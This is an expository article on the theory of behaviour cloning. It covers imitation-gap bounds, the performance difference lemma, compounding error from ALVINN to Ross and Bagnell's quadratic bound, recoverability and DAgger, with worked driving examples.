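# Behaviour cloning: bounds on the gap between an imitated policy and the optimal one

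## What behaviour cloning is and how its shortfall is measured

Behaviour cloning teaches a machine a task by training it to predict a demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator may be a person driving a car, an operator moving a robot arm by remote control, or a large language model writing answers for a smaller one to copy. The training data are recordings that pair each situation with the action the demonstrator took in it. The learner fits a function from situations to actions, much as an image classifier fits a function from photographs to labels, and it receives no score for how well the task went. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it needs neither trial and error nor access to the demonstrator once the recordings exist.

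Training measures only how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, but people want it to perform well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it then meets. The theory of behaviour cloning consists mostly of bounds on how much reward the cloned policy can lose.

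### States, actions and value

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. One run of the task lasts $H$ decisions, where $H$ is called the horizon. In driving, for example, the car is in a state $s_h$ at step $h$ (its position and speed, the bend ahead, the traffic). The driver takes an action $a_h$ (a turn of the wheel, pressure on a pedal) and receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$, and the car moves to a new state $s_{h+1}$ with probability $P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$. The reward and these probabilities depend on the past only through $s_h$ and $a_h$, so the state has to contain any information about earlier steps that affects what happens next.

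A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. If it always puts all the probability on one action, it is deterministic. Its value is the expected total reward of a run,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Two finer quantities break this total down. $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the reward that $\pi$ can expect from step $h$ to the end, starting in state $s$. $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the action at step $h$ is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have done there, and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. They satisfy

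$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s'),\qquad V_h^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q_h^{\pi}(s,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}^{\pi}=0$, since nothing follows the last step.

Finally, $d_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that a run of $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$. A clumsy driver's $d_h$ puts much more weight on the grass verge than a careful driver's, which puts almost none there. Image classification has no such dependence on the learner's behaviour, since a classifier's guess about one photograph does not change which photograph comes next.

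Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, separate the length of a task from the size of its rewards by assuming that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and some $R$. If the car can earn up to one point at every step, $R$ is $H$, but if it earns only a single point for arriving, $R$ is 1 however long the road. Other papers treat tasks with no fixed end. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $H$.

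### The cloning objective

Suppose the data are $n$ runs of the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, with $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ the state and action at step $h$ of run $i$. The learner has a policy class $\Pi$, the set of policies its model can represent, and picks the member that best predicts the recorded actions. For deterministic policies the obvious measure is the 0-1 loss, the share of recorded steps on which policy and demonstrator disagree:

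$$\hat L_{01}(\pi)=\frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\{\pi_h(s_h^i)\neq a_h^i\}.$$

Practitioners mostly use the log loss instead,

$$\hat L_{\log}(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}.$$

If the policy gives the demonstrated action probability 0.8 at some step, that step adds 0.22 to this sum (using natural logarithms). A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of zero makes the loss infinite.

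The choice of loss matters when the demonstrator varies its behaviour. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that minimising the log loss over all possible policies makes the learner reproduce the observed action frequencies. If the recordings show a driver turning left at a junction seven times out of ten, the log-loss clone turns left there with probability 0.7, whereas a deterministic clone that minimises the 0-1 loss always turns left. At a junction missing from the recordings, neither loss affects what the clone does.

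Training a language model on example answers has this form. The state is the prompt and the answer so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the old one with that token added. $H$ is the length of the answer. The log loss above is then the ordinary next-token training loss, which is why Foster and colleagues describe it as the basis of autoregressive language modelling. When a model learns from a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, the stronger model is the demonstrator. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) treats distillation as imitation learning, alongside robotics. The paper notes that if only a correct final answer is rewarded, $R$ stays constant while $H$ may run to thousands of tokens.

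### The gap to the demonstrator and the gap to the optimum

Let $\pi^\star$ be the best possible policy and $\hat\pi$ the cloned one. The optimality gap splits in two:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\big[J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_E)\big]}_{\text{demonstrator's own shortfall}}+\underbrace{\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{imitation gap}}.$$

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, gave the imitation gap its name. Nearly all the theorems are about it alone, and for a sensible reason: with no rewards in the data, the learner has no evidence about how good the demonstrator is. The papers do not make this easy to see. Rajaraman and colleagues call the imitation gap "suboptimality", Foster and colleagues call it "regret", and both write $\pi^\star$ for the demonstrator, so a bound on $J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)$ in either paper is a bound on the imitation gap. (Foster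 and colleagues do stress that their $\pi^\star$ is "not assumed to be optimal".)

The imitation gap can be negative, unlike the demonstrator's own shortfall. Suppose a car passes ten identical junctions, scores one point for each junction at which it gives way, and does nothing at one junction that affects the next. The best policy scores 10. A demonstrator that gives way with probability 0.9 scores 9 on average. With unlimited recordings, a clone trained with log loss copies the 0.9 and also scores 9 on average, so its imitation gap is 0 and its optimality gap is 1. A deterministic clone trained with 0-1 loss takes the majority action at every junction and scores 10, so its imitation gap is −1. It outscores the demonstrator only because the majority action is right. If the demonstrator gives way only 40% of the time, it scores 4 on average, while the majority clone never gives way and scores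 0, so the imitation gap is +4.

Xu and colleagues bound the absolute difference between the clone's value and the demonstrator's, which limits how much better the clone can do as well as how much worse. The clone's shortfall from the optimal policy therefore differs from the demonstrator's by at most that bound.

One more source of variation is the data. A different batch of recordings gives a different clone, so $J(\hat\pi)$ is a random quantity. In the junction example, suppose the log-loss learner gets a single run of ten junctions from the 0.9 demonstrator. With probability 0.35 that run happens to contain no mistakes and the clone is perfect. With probability 0.26 it contains two or more, and the clone is worse than the demonstrator. Rajaraman and colleagues deal with this by averaging over draws of the data, bounding $J(\pi_E)-\mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)]$. The same average applied to the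 optimality gap is the value bias:

$$\text{value bias}=J(\pi^\star)-\mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)]=\big[J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_E)\big]+\big[J(\pi_E)-\mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)]\big].$$

In the junction example it is exactly 1 regardless of the amount of data, because the observed frequencies are right on average. Usually it starts higher and falls as $n$ grows. Its persistent part, which remains as $n$ goes to infinity, consists of the demonstrator's own shortfall and any imitation gap that more data cannot close.

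Foster and colleagues instead state bounds that hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the data. If the imitation gap is at most $b$ with that probability, its average is at most $b+\delta R$, since no run can lose more than $R$.

### The performance difference lemma

Prediction errors happen at single steps and value belongs to whole runs. The bridge between them is an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for discounted tasks. In the finite-horizon form that Viano and colleagues use, any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

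$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi'_h(a\mid s)-\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a)\Big].$$

The states come from one policy and the $Q$ function from the other.

For the proof, follow a run of $\pi$ while keeping account of $V^{\pi'}$, the reward $\pi'$ would expect from each state along the way. Adding up the changes in that account gives

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[V_{h+1}^{\pi'}(s_{h+1})-V_h^{\pi'}(s_h)\big]=-V_1^{\pi'}(s_1),$$

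because every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and $V_{H+1}^{\pi'}=0$. Add the rewards of the run to both sides and average over runs of $\pi$. The right-hand side becomes $J(\pi)-J(\pi')$, since both policies start from the same distribution of first states. On the left, the average of $r_h+V_{h+1}^{\pi'}(s_{h+1})$ given $s_h$ and $a_h$ is by definition $Q_h^{\pi'}(s_h,a_h)$. So

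$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[Q_h^{\pi'}(s_h,a_h)-V_h^{\pi'}(s_h)\big].$$

Writing $V_h^{\pi'}(s)$ as $\sum_a\pi'_h(a\mid s)Q_h^{\pi'}(s,a)$ and changing the sign gives the lemma. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, instead proves the discounted version by recursion, splitting off the first step and repeating the argument on the remaining steps.

The lemma applies to demonstrator and clone in two ways. With $\pi'=\pi_E$ and $\pi=\hat\pi$, the average runs over the clone's states:

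$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\hat\pi}}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_{E,h}(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)\Big].$$

Exchange the roles and flip the sign, and it runs over the demonstrator's:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi_E}}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_{E,h}(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\Big].$$

Both are exact, and a two-step driving example shows where each one assigns the lost reward. The car starts in its lane. Keeping the lane earns 1. Swerving earns 0 and puts the car on the verge, where steering back earns 0.5 and driving straight on earns 0. The demonstrator always keeps its lane and would steer back from the verge. The clone swerves with probability 0.1 whenever it is in lane and, because its training data contains no examples from the verge, drives straight on there. The demonstrator's value is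 2 and the clone's is $0.9+0.81=1.71$, so the imitation gap is 0.29.

Over the clone's states, a swerve at step 1 loses $2-0.5=1.5$ if the demonstrator drives afterwards. The swerve has probability 0.1, so it contributes 0.15. At step 2 the clone is in lane with probability 0.9 and loses 0.1 on average there, which contributes 0.09. It is on the verge with probability 0.1 and loses 0.5 there, which contributes 0.05. The sum is 0.29. Over the demonstrator's states, the swerve at step 1 loses $1.9-0=1.9$, because the clone will be driving on the verge afterwards, and this contributes 0.19. The demonstrator never reaches the verge, so step 2 contributes only the in-lane loss of 0.10. The sum is again 0.29.

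Averaging over the demonstrator's states matches the data, but the result depends on $Q^{\hat\pi}$, which includes the clone's behaviour in states the recordings don't cover. In the worst case, a single wrong action loses all the reward left in the run, which leads to the quadratic bound. Averaging over the clone's states replaces $Q^{\hat\pi}$ with $Q^{\pi_E}$, which gives a much smaller bound when the demonstrator can recover from a mistake. However, as Swamy and colleagues note, evaluating this average requires running the clone's policy and having a demonstrator who is willing to say what they would do in the states the clone reaches.

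Kakade and Langford had already noted this "measure mismatch" in ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner measures its possible improvements at the states it visits, but how far it falls short of the optimum depends on the states an optimal policy visits.

### Distances between distributions

Bounds on the imitation gap also need a measure of how far apart two policies are. Three are in common use. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $x$:

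$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2.$$

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference in probability that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is not symmetric, and it is infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ is symmetric and never exceeds 2. (Some textbooks put a factor of ½ in front of it; Foster and colleagues do not.)

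Suppose there are two outcomes, left and right. The demonstrator chooses between them at random in the middle column of the table and always turns left in the last column.

| | Demonstrator 0.9 / 0.1, clone 0.8 / 0.2 | Demonstrator 1 / 0, clone 0.9 / 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| KL, demonstrator relative to clone | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.020 | 0.103 |

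Total variation is the same in both columns, but the squared Hellinger distance is five times larger when the demonstrator is deterministic. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) shows that if one of the two distributions puts all its weight on a single outcome, $D_H^2$ lies between TV and twice TV. When both are random, $D_H^2$ can be as small as order $\mathrm{TV}^2$. With $n$ samples, $D_H^2$ typically falls in proportion to $1/n$. TV then falls at the same rate if the demonstrator is deterministic, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if it is random.

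These distances are most useful between distributions over whole runs. Write $\mathbb{P}^{\pi}$ for the distribution of runs under $\pi$. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy. Minimising the summed log loss therefore picks the policy under which the recorded runs were most probable, so log-loss cloning is maximum likelihood estimation of $\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}$. Since total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the imitation gap is at most $R\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E},\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi})$. Much of the recent theory instead uses the Hellinger distance between $\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}$ and $\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}$, because the log loss controls it directly. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) calls imitation essentially equivalent, in the worst case over tasks, to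 learning the demonstrator's run distribution in Hellinger distance.

### Realizability and coverage

Most positive results assume realizability, meaning that the policy class $\Pi$ contains $\pi_E$. If it does not, the class is misspecified. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a decomposition that helps show the effect of this assumption. The expected log loss equals the entropy of the demonstrator's actions, which no learner can remove, plus the KL divergence from demonstrator to clone. In the table's middle column, the entropy is 0.325 and the clone's expected loss is 0.362, and the difference is the 0.037 listed there.

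Under realizability, a learner with unlimited data and perfect optimisation reduces the KL term to zero at every state the demonstrator visits. The clone then chooses its first action with the same probabilities as the demonstrator, so it reaches each second state with the same probabilities, and so on through the run. Its runs therefore have the same distribution as the demonstrator's, the imitation gap is zero, and the persistent part of the value bias is the demonstrator's own shortfall.

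Realizability can fail because the model is too small or because the learner sees less than the demonstrator did. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the car's camera cannot see, the camera may record the same image when the road is clear and the driver keeps going. No function of the image can match the driver in both situations, so some imitation loss remains however many runs the learner collects. A sufficient condition for a zero imitation gap, given in *RAIL* (2026), is that the demonstrator's extra observations carry no further information about its action once the learner's observation is known.

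Realizability concerns the learner's model. The coverage coefficient is about the data. For a target policy $\pi$ and a data source with state-action probabilities $d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)$, it is

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the version for discounted tasks, with the optimal policy as target. The coefficient is at least 1, because two sets of probabilities that both sum to one cannot have every ratio below one. It is close to 1 when the data come from something close to the target policy. On the road with ten junctions, the optimal policy has a coefficient of $1/0.9\approx1.1$ relative to the demonstrator that gives way 90% of the time, and 2.5 relative to the one that does so 40% of the time. If the demonstrator never gave way, the coefficient would be infinite, which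 is the case of support restriction. A small coefficient means only that the data include good behaviour, not that cloning will do well. With a coefficient of 1.1, the log-loss clone still loses a point.

For any non-negative error $f$, the average of $f$ over the target policy's states and actions is at most the coefficient $C^{\pi}$ times its average over the data. Kakade and Langford used a ratio of this kind, over states only, to bound the optimality gap using errors at the learner's states. Ideally, the same inequality would apply with the clone as target and the demonstrations as data, so that a small prediction error on the demonstrations would imply a small one at the states the clone visits. In the two-step drive, however, the clone is on the verge at step 2 with probability 0.1 and the demonstrator with probability 0, so the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound.

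## How small errors grow with the length of the task, 1988 to 2011

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* (1988), took a coarse camera image and a laser range reading and chose among 45 steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It learned from 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each paired with the correct direction. On new simulated pictures, the network came within two directions of the correct one about 90% of the time, and it drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but warned that the network would need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate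 driving.

By 1991 the network was learning from a human driver. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, about five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour were enough to train it. But a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of the van off centre, and the network may stray there when it drives itself. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres. This produced 14 extra images of a van up to 1.75 metres out of position, and he calculated the correct steering for each with a simple adjustment to the driver's own. Trained this way, the network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau described drift as an expected problem but ran no trial without the shifted images, so he did not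 measure how far a plain clone would have strayed.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much such drift can cost. Suppose that the demonstrator is deterministic and each step earns between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator at step $h$ of the demonstrator's own run, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_h$ over the $H$ steps. Then

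$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le H^2\varepsilon.$$

This bounds the imitation gap.

The proof, which Sokolov (2018) sets out in *Behavioral Cloning* in terms of costs, divides runs according to whether a mistake has happened yet. Let $p_h$ be the probability that clone and demonstrator have agreed at every step before $h$, and let $e_h$ be the probability that they disagree at step $h$ if they have agreed until then. As long as they agree, they pass through the same states with the same probabilities. At step $h$ there are two cases:

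- With probability $p_h$ there has been no mistake yet. The clone's expected reward at this step is then at most $e_h$ below the demonstrator's, because only a disagreement now can cost anything, and it costs at most 1.
- With probability $1-p_h$ there has been a mistake. The clone could be anywhere, and the proof assumes that it loses the full point.

The expected loss at step $h$ is therefore at most $p_he_h+(1-p_h)$, which is the probability that the first disagreement comes at step $h$ or earlier. The probability that it comes exactly at step $i$ is $p_ie_i$. This is at most $\varepsilon_i$, which counts every disagreement at step $i$ and not only first ones. So the loss at step $h$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_h$, and over the whole run

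$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\varepsilon_i=\sum_{i=1}^{H}(H-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i\le H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\varepsilon_i=H^2\varepsilon.$$

A wrong action at step $i$ can lose at most the $H-i+1$ points still to come, so the performance difference lemma, averaged over the demonstrator's states, gives the middle sum.

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the policy can make a mistake, because the probability of at least one disagreement in a run is at most $H\varepsilon$. The other comes from the reward that a mistake can lose. If a whole run can earn at most $R$, the bound is $RH\varepsilon$. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) covers such a case, in which only the final step carries a cost, of 0 or 1, and the bound falls to $H\varepsilon$.

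Rajaraman and colleagues call the extra factor of $H$ "error compounding". They write the bound as the smaller of $H$ and $\varepsilon H^2$, because a policy can lose at most $H$ points in a run. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/H$. It also uses only the 0-1 error rate. Foster and colleagues later showed that training with the log loss can avoid the extra factor of $H$.

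### Examples that reach the bound

Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the loss is as large as the worst-case bound allows. In Sokolov's account, it has three states, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The run starts in $s_0$. The demonstrator plays $a_1$ there, moves to $s_1$, and then plays $a_2$ for the rest of the run. Playing $a_2$ first leads instead to $s_2$, which the demonstrator never visits but where it would play $a_1$. An action earns 1 if it matches the demonstrator's and 0 otherwise.

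In $s_0$ the clone plays $a_1$ with probability $1-\varepsilon H$ and $a_2$ with probability $\varepsilon H$. In every other state it always plays $a_2$. The demonstrator spends one of its $H$ steps in $s_0$ and the rest in $s_1$, where the clone makes no mistakes, so the clone's average error on the demonstrator's states is $\varepsilon H/H=\varepsilon$. But if the clone starts wrongly, it goes to $s_2$, is wrong at every step from then on and loses $H$ points. This happens with probability $\varepsilon H$, so the average loss is $H^2\varepsilon$. A clone whose mistakes do no lasting harm can have the same average error rate.

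Sokolov also works through an earlier example by Kääriäinen, about labelling a sequence. The learner has to write a string of identical bits, and it predicts each bit from the one before. In training, the previous bit is always the correct one. (Translation models have long trained in the same way, on the correct preceding words, a practice known as teacher forcing.) When the learner runs alone, the previous bit is its own prediction. It copies that bit with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flips it with probability $\varepsilon$, so after one flip it goes on copying the wrong bit until another flip happens to put it right. The expected number of wrong bits is

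$$\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big)\approx\tfrac12H(H+1)\,\varepsilon$$

for small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 bits, that is 4.7 wrong bits, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not carry over.

Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes a task with two buttons in which the right choice depends on the picture displayed and the previous choice. After one wrong press, a learner that follows the correct rule keeps giving wrong answers. Only a second mistake would put the learner back on track, and a demonstrator who makes no mistakes never shows how to recover.

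The same growth appears in discounted tasks, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $H$. In an example from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020), the agent makes one choice that matters and then stays permanently in a state that gives a reward of either $+1$ or $-1$ per step. The demonstrator chooses the better state with probability 0.9 and the clone with probability 0.85. With $\gamma=0.99$, this difference lowers the clone's expected discounted return by 9.9. But the starting state has a weight of only $1-\gamma=0.01$ among the states the demonstrator visits, so the average total variation between the two policies' actions is 0.0005. The gap in return is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2=19{,}800$ times that average.

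### One mistake on a hundred-step road

Suppose a car earns 1 for every step on the road, over $H=100$ steps. At each step on the road, the clone steers wrongly with probability $\varepsilon=0.001$, in which case it earns nothing for that step.

If the car never returns after leaving the road, it completes step $h$ on the road with probability $0.999^h$. Its value is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{100}0.999^h\approx95.1,$$

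so it loses about 4.9 points on average. If it is always back in time for the next step, each mistake costs one point and the expected loss is $100\times0.001=0.1$. The two cars have the same error rate on the road and differ only in what happens after a mistake.

The bound $H^2\varepsilon$ is 10, about twice the loss of the car that never returns. That car's mistakes are spread evenly along the road, so on average it has already earned half the reward when it makes one. If the clone instead steers perfectly except at the first step, where it errs with probability 0.1, its average error rate is still 0.001, but each mistake forfeits all the reward for the run, and the loss is the full 10.

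The difference between the two cars widens as the road gets longer. The table keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.001.

| Length $H$ | Loss if back by the next step | Loss if it never returns | $H^2\varepsilon$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Most real tasks fall between the two car examples. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) suggests treating the horizon in the bound as an effective horizon, the time over which a single mistake can do damage, rather than the total number of decisions.

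### When the demonstrator varies its actions

Ross and Bagnell assumed a deterministic demonstrator. At about the same time, Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, allowed one that acts at random. They took a deterministic clone that fails to predict the demonstrator's action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they proved two bounds on the imitation gap:

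$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2,\qquad J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le4\varepsilon H^3+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta=J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_E)$ is the demonstrator's own shortfall. For a demonstrator close to optimal, $\Delta$ is small and the gap is of order $\varepsilon$ instead of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Halving the bound then takes half the prediction error instead of a quarter of it, and so, Syed and Schapire argued, far fewer demonstrations. The clone's distance from the optimum is at most $4\varepsilon H^3+2\Delta$.

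The square root arises because the proof has to handle two kinds of disagreement at once. The demonstrator may occasionally depart from the clone's action, or the clone may predict badly in a few states. The proof sets a threshold $\varepsilon_1$ and treats a state as well predicted if the demonstrator takes the clone's action there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_1$. The badly predicted states can have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1$ at each step, or the overall error would exceed $\varepsilon$. They add at most $H^2\varepsilon/\varepsilon_1$ to the gap between the clone's value and the demonstrator's. In the well-predicted states the clone leaves out the demonstrator's rare choices, which adds at most $H^2\varepsilon_1$. The sum is smallest at $\varepsilon_1=\sqrt\varepsilon$, which gives $2\sqrt\varepsilon H^2$.

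The demonstrator's quality affects the cost of leaving out rare choices. Suppose for a moment that every state is well predicted. At most a fraction $H\varepsilon_1$ of runs then contain a rare choice, and even if the demonstrator makes each such choice as well as possible, those runs cannot average more than the optimal value. So

$$J(\pi_E)\le(1-H\varepsilon_1)\,J(\hat\pi)+H\varepsilon_1\,J(\pi^\star),$$

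and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{H\varepsilon_1}{1-H\varepsilon_1}\,\Delta.$$

If the demonstrator is near the optimum, its rare choices cannot earn much more reward than its usual ones would, so a clone loses little by dropping them. The proof can then use a much looser threshold, $\varepsilon_1=1/(2H)$, which does not have to shrink with $\varepsilon$. With that threshold, the badly predicted states add $2\varepsilon H^3$ to the bound. The same amount is added again because the proof applies the inequality to a version of the demonstrator already altered in those states.

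The $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate comes from this proof, however, and a shorter argument gives order $\varepsilon$ for a demonstrator of any quality. In all but a fraction $H\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's runs, the clone would have taken all the same actions. The clone produces each of these runs with at least the demonstrator's probability, because it takes those actions with certainty. It therefore earns at least as much as the demonstrator does from these runs. The remaining runs contribute at most $H\cdot H\varepsilon$ to the demonstrator's expected reward, so the imitation gap is again at most $H^2\varepsilon$. Syed and Schapire use this counting argument inside their proof, but only after introducing the threshold. At $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, their two bounds are 63 and $40+\Delta$, while the direct one is 0.1.

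The demonstrator's quality matters when $\varepsilon$ cannot be small. Syed and Schapire give the example of an optimal demonstrator that picks at random between two actions in every state. A deterministic clone will fail to predict the demonstrator's action at least half the time, however many recordings there are, so none of these bounds guarantees anything. But because the demonstrator is optimal, both actions must be optimal, and so the clone is optimal whichever it copies. With a poor demonstrator, the clone could learn the worse action, as the majority clone did at the junctions.

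### Recoverability

The quadratic bound assumes that a mistake ruins the rest of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced this assumption with a quantity that depends on the task. The recoverability $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards:

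$$\mu=\max_{h,s,a}\big[V_h^{\pi_E}(s)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big],$$

where $s$ ranges over the states that the clone can reach. (A small $\mu$ means that recovery is easy.) On the hundred-step road, $\mu$ is 1 if the demonstrator can steer straight back and 100 if leaving the road is final. More generally, Ross and colleagues note that $\mu$ stays constant as $H$ grows if the demonstrator gets back within a few steps to the kind of state it would have been in anyway. If the effect of a mistake shrinks by a constant factor at every step, the total cost is a geometric series and does not depend on how long the run is.

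The bound follows from the performance difference lemma, this time averaged over the clone's states:

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\hat\pi}}\big[V_h^{\pi_E}(s)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\hat\pi_h(s))\big]\le\mu H\varepsilon_{\text{own}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is the clone's average error rate in the states it reaches itself. Each term in the sum is zero when the clone and demonstrator agree and at most $\mu$ when they don't. Ross and colleagues prove the inequality using mixed drives in which the clone takes the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator takes the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes one action and widens the gap by at most $\mu$ times the probability that this action is wrong. Repeating this $H$ times turns the demonstrator's drive into the clone's.

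The result is linear in $H$ if $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ are both constant, but behaviour cloning gives no control over $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. Suppose the demonstrator could steer back onto the hundred-step road at once, while the clone, with no recordings from the verge, keeps driving along the verge. The right action is then available at every step, but the clone misses it whenever it is on the verge. Its error rate is 0.001 on the demonstrator's states but about 0.049 on its own. With $\mu=1$ the bound is $100\times0.049=4.9$, the same loss as before, with the compounding now included in the error rate.

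### DAgger

Reducing $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ requires training examples from the states that the learner reaches. Ross and Bagnell had proposed getting them directly through forward training, which fits a separate policy for each step. The learner takes the first step with its first policy, the demonstrator acts at the second step, and the learner trains its second policy on the resulting data. The learner then takes two steps before the demonstrator acts, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the distribution of states it will later face. But a thousand-step task needs a thousand policies, and the learner has no complete policy until it has trained the last one.

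DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues put in its place. It trains one policy repeatedly:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the learner fits a policy to the recordings, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The learner runs this policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The demonstrator gives the action it would have taken in each of those states. The learner records these answers but does not carry them out.
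4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, the learner keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

In step 2, the demonstrator can also take control some of the time, with a probability that falls each round. This keeps weak early policies from filling the data with states a better policy would never reach.

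The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of learners that make a sequence of choices and see the loss of each one afterwards. In round $i$ the learner runs policy $\hat\pi_i$ and its loss is the error of $\hat\pi_i$ on the states of that round, which is exactly the policy's $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average error, over the states of all $N$ rounds, of the best single policy in $\Pi$ chosen with hindsight. A learner has no regret if its average loss exceeds $\varepsilon_N$ by an amount $\gamma_N$ that goes to zero as $N$ grows. Refitting to all past data has this property for strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), with $\gamma_N$ falling about as fast as $1/N$. At least one policy must do no worse than the average, so for that policy

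$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mu H(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N).$$

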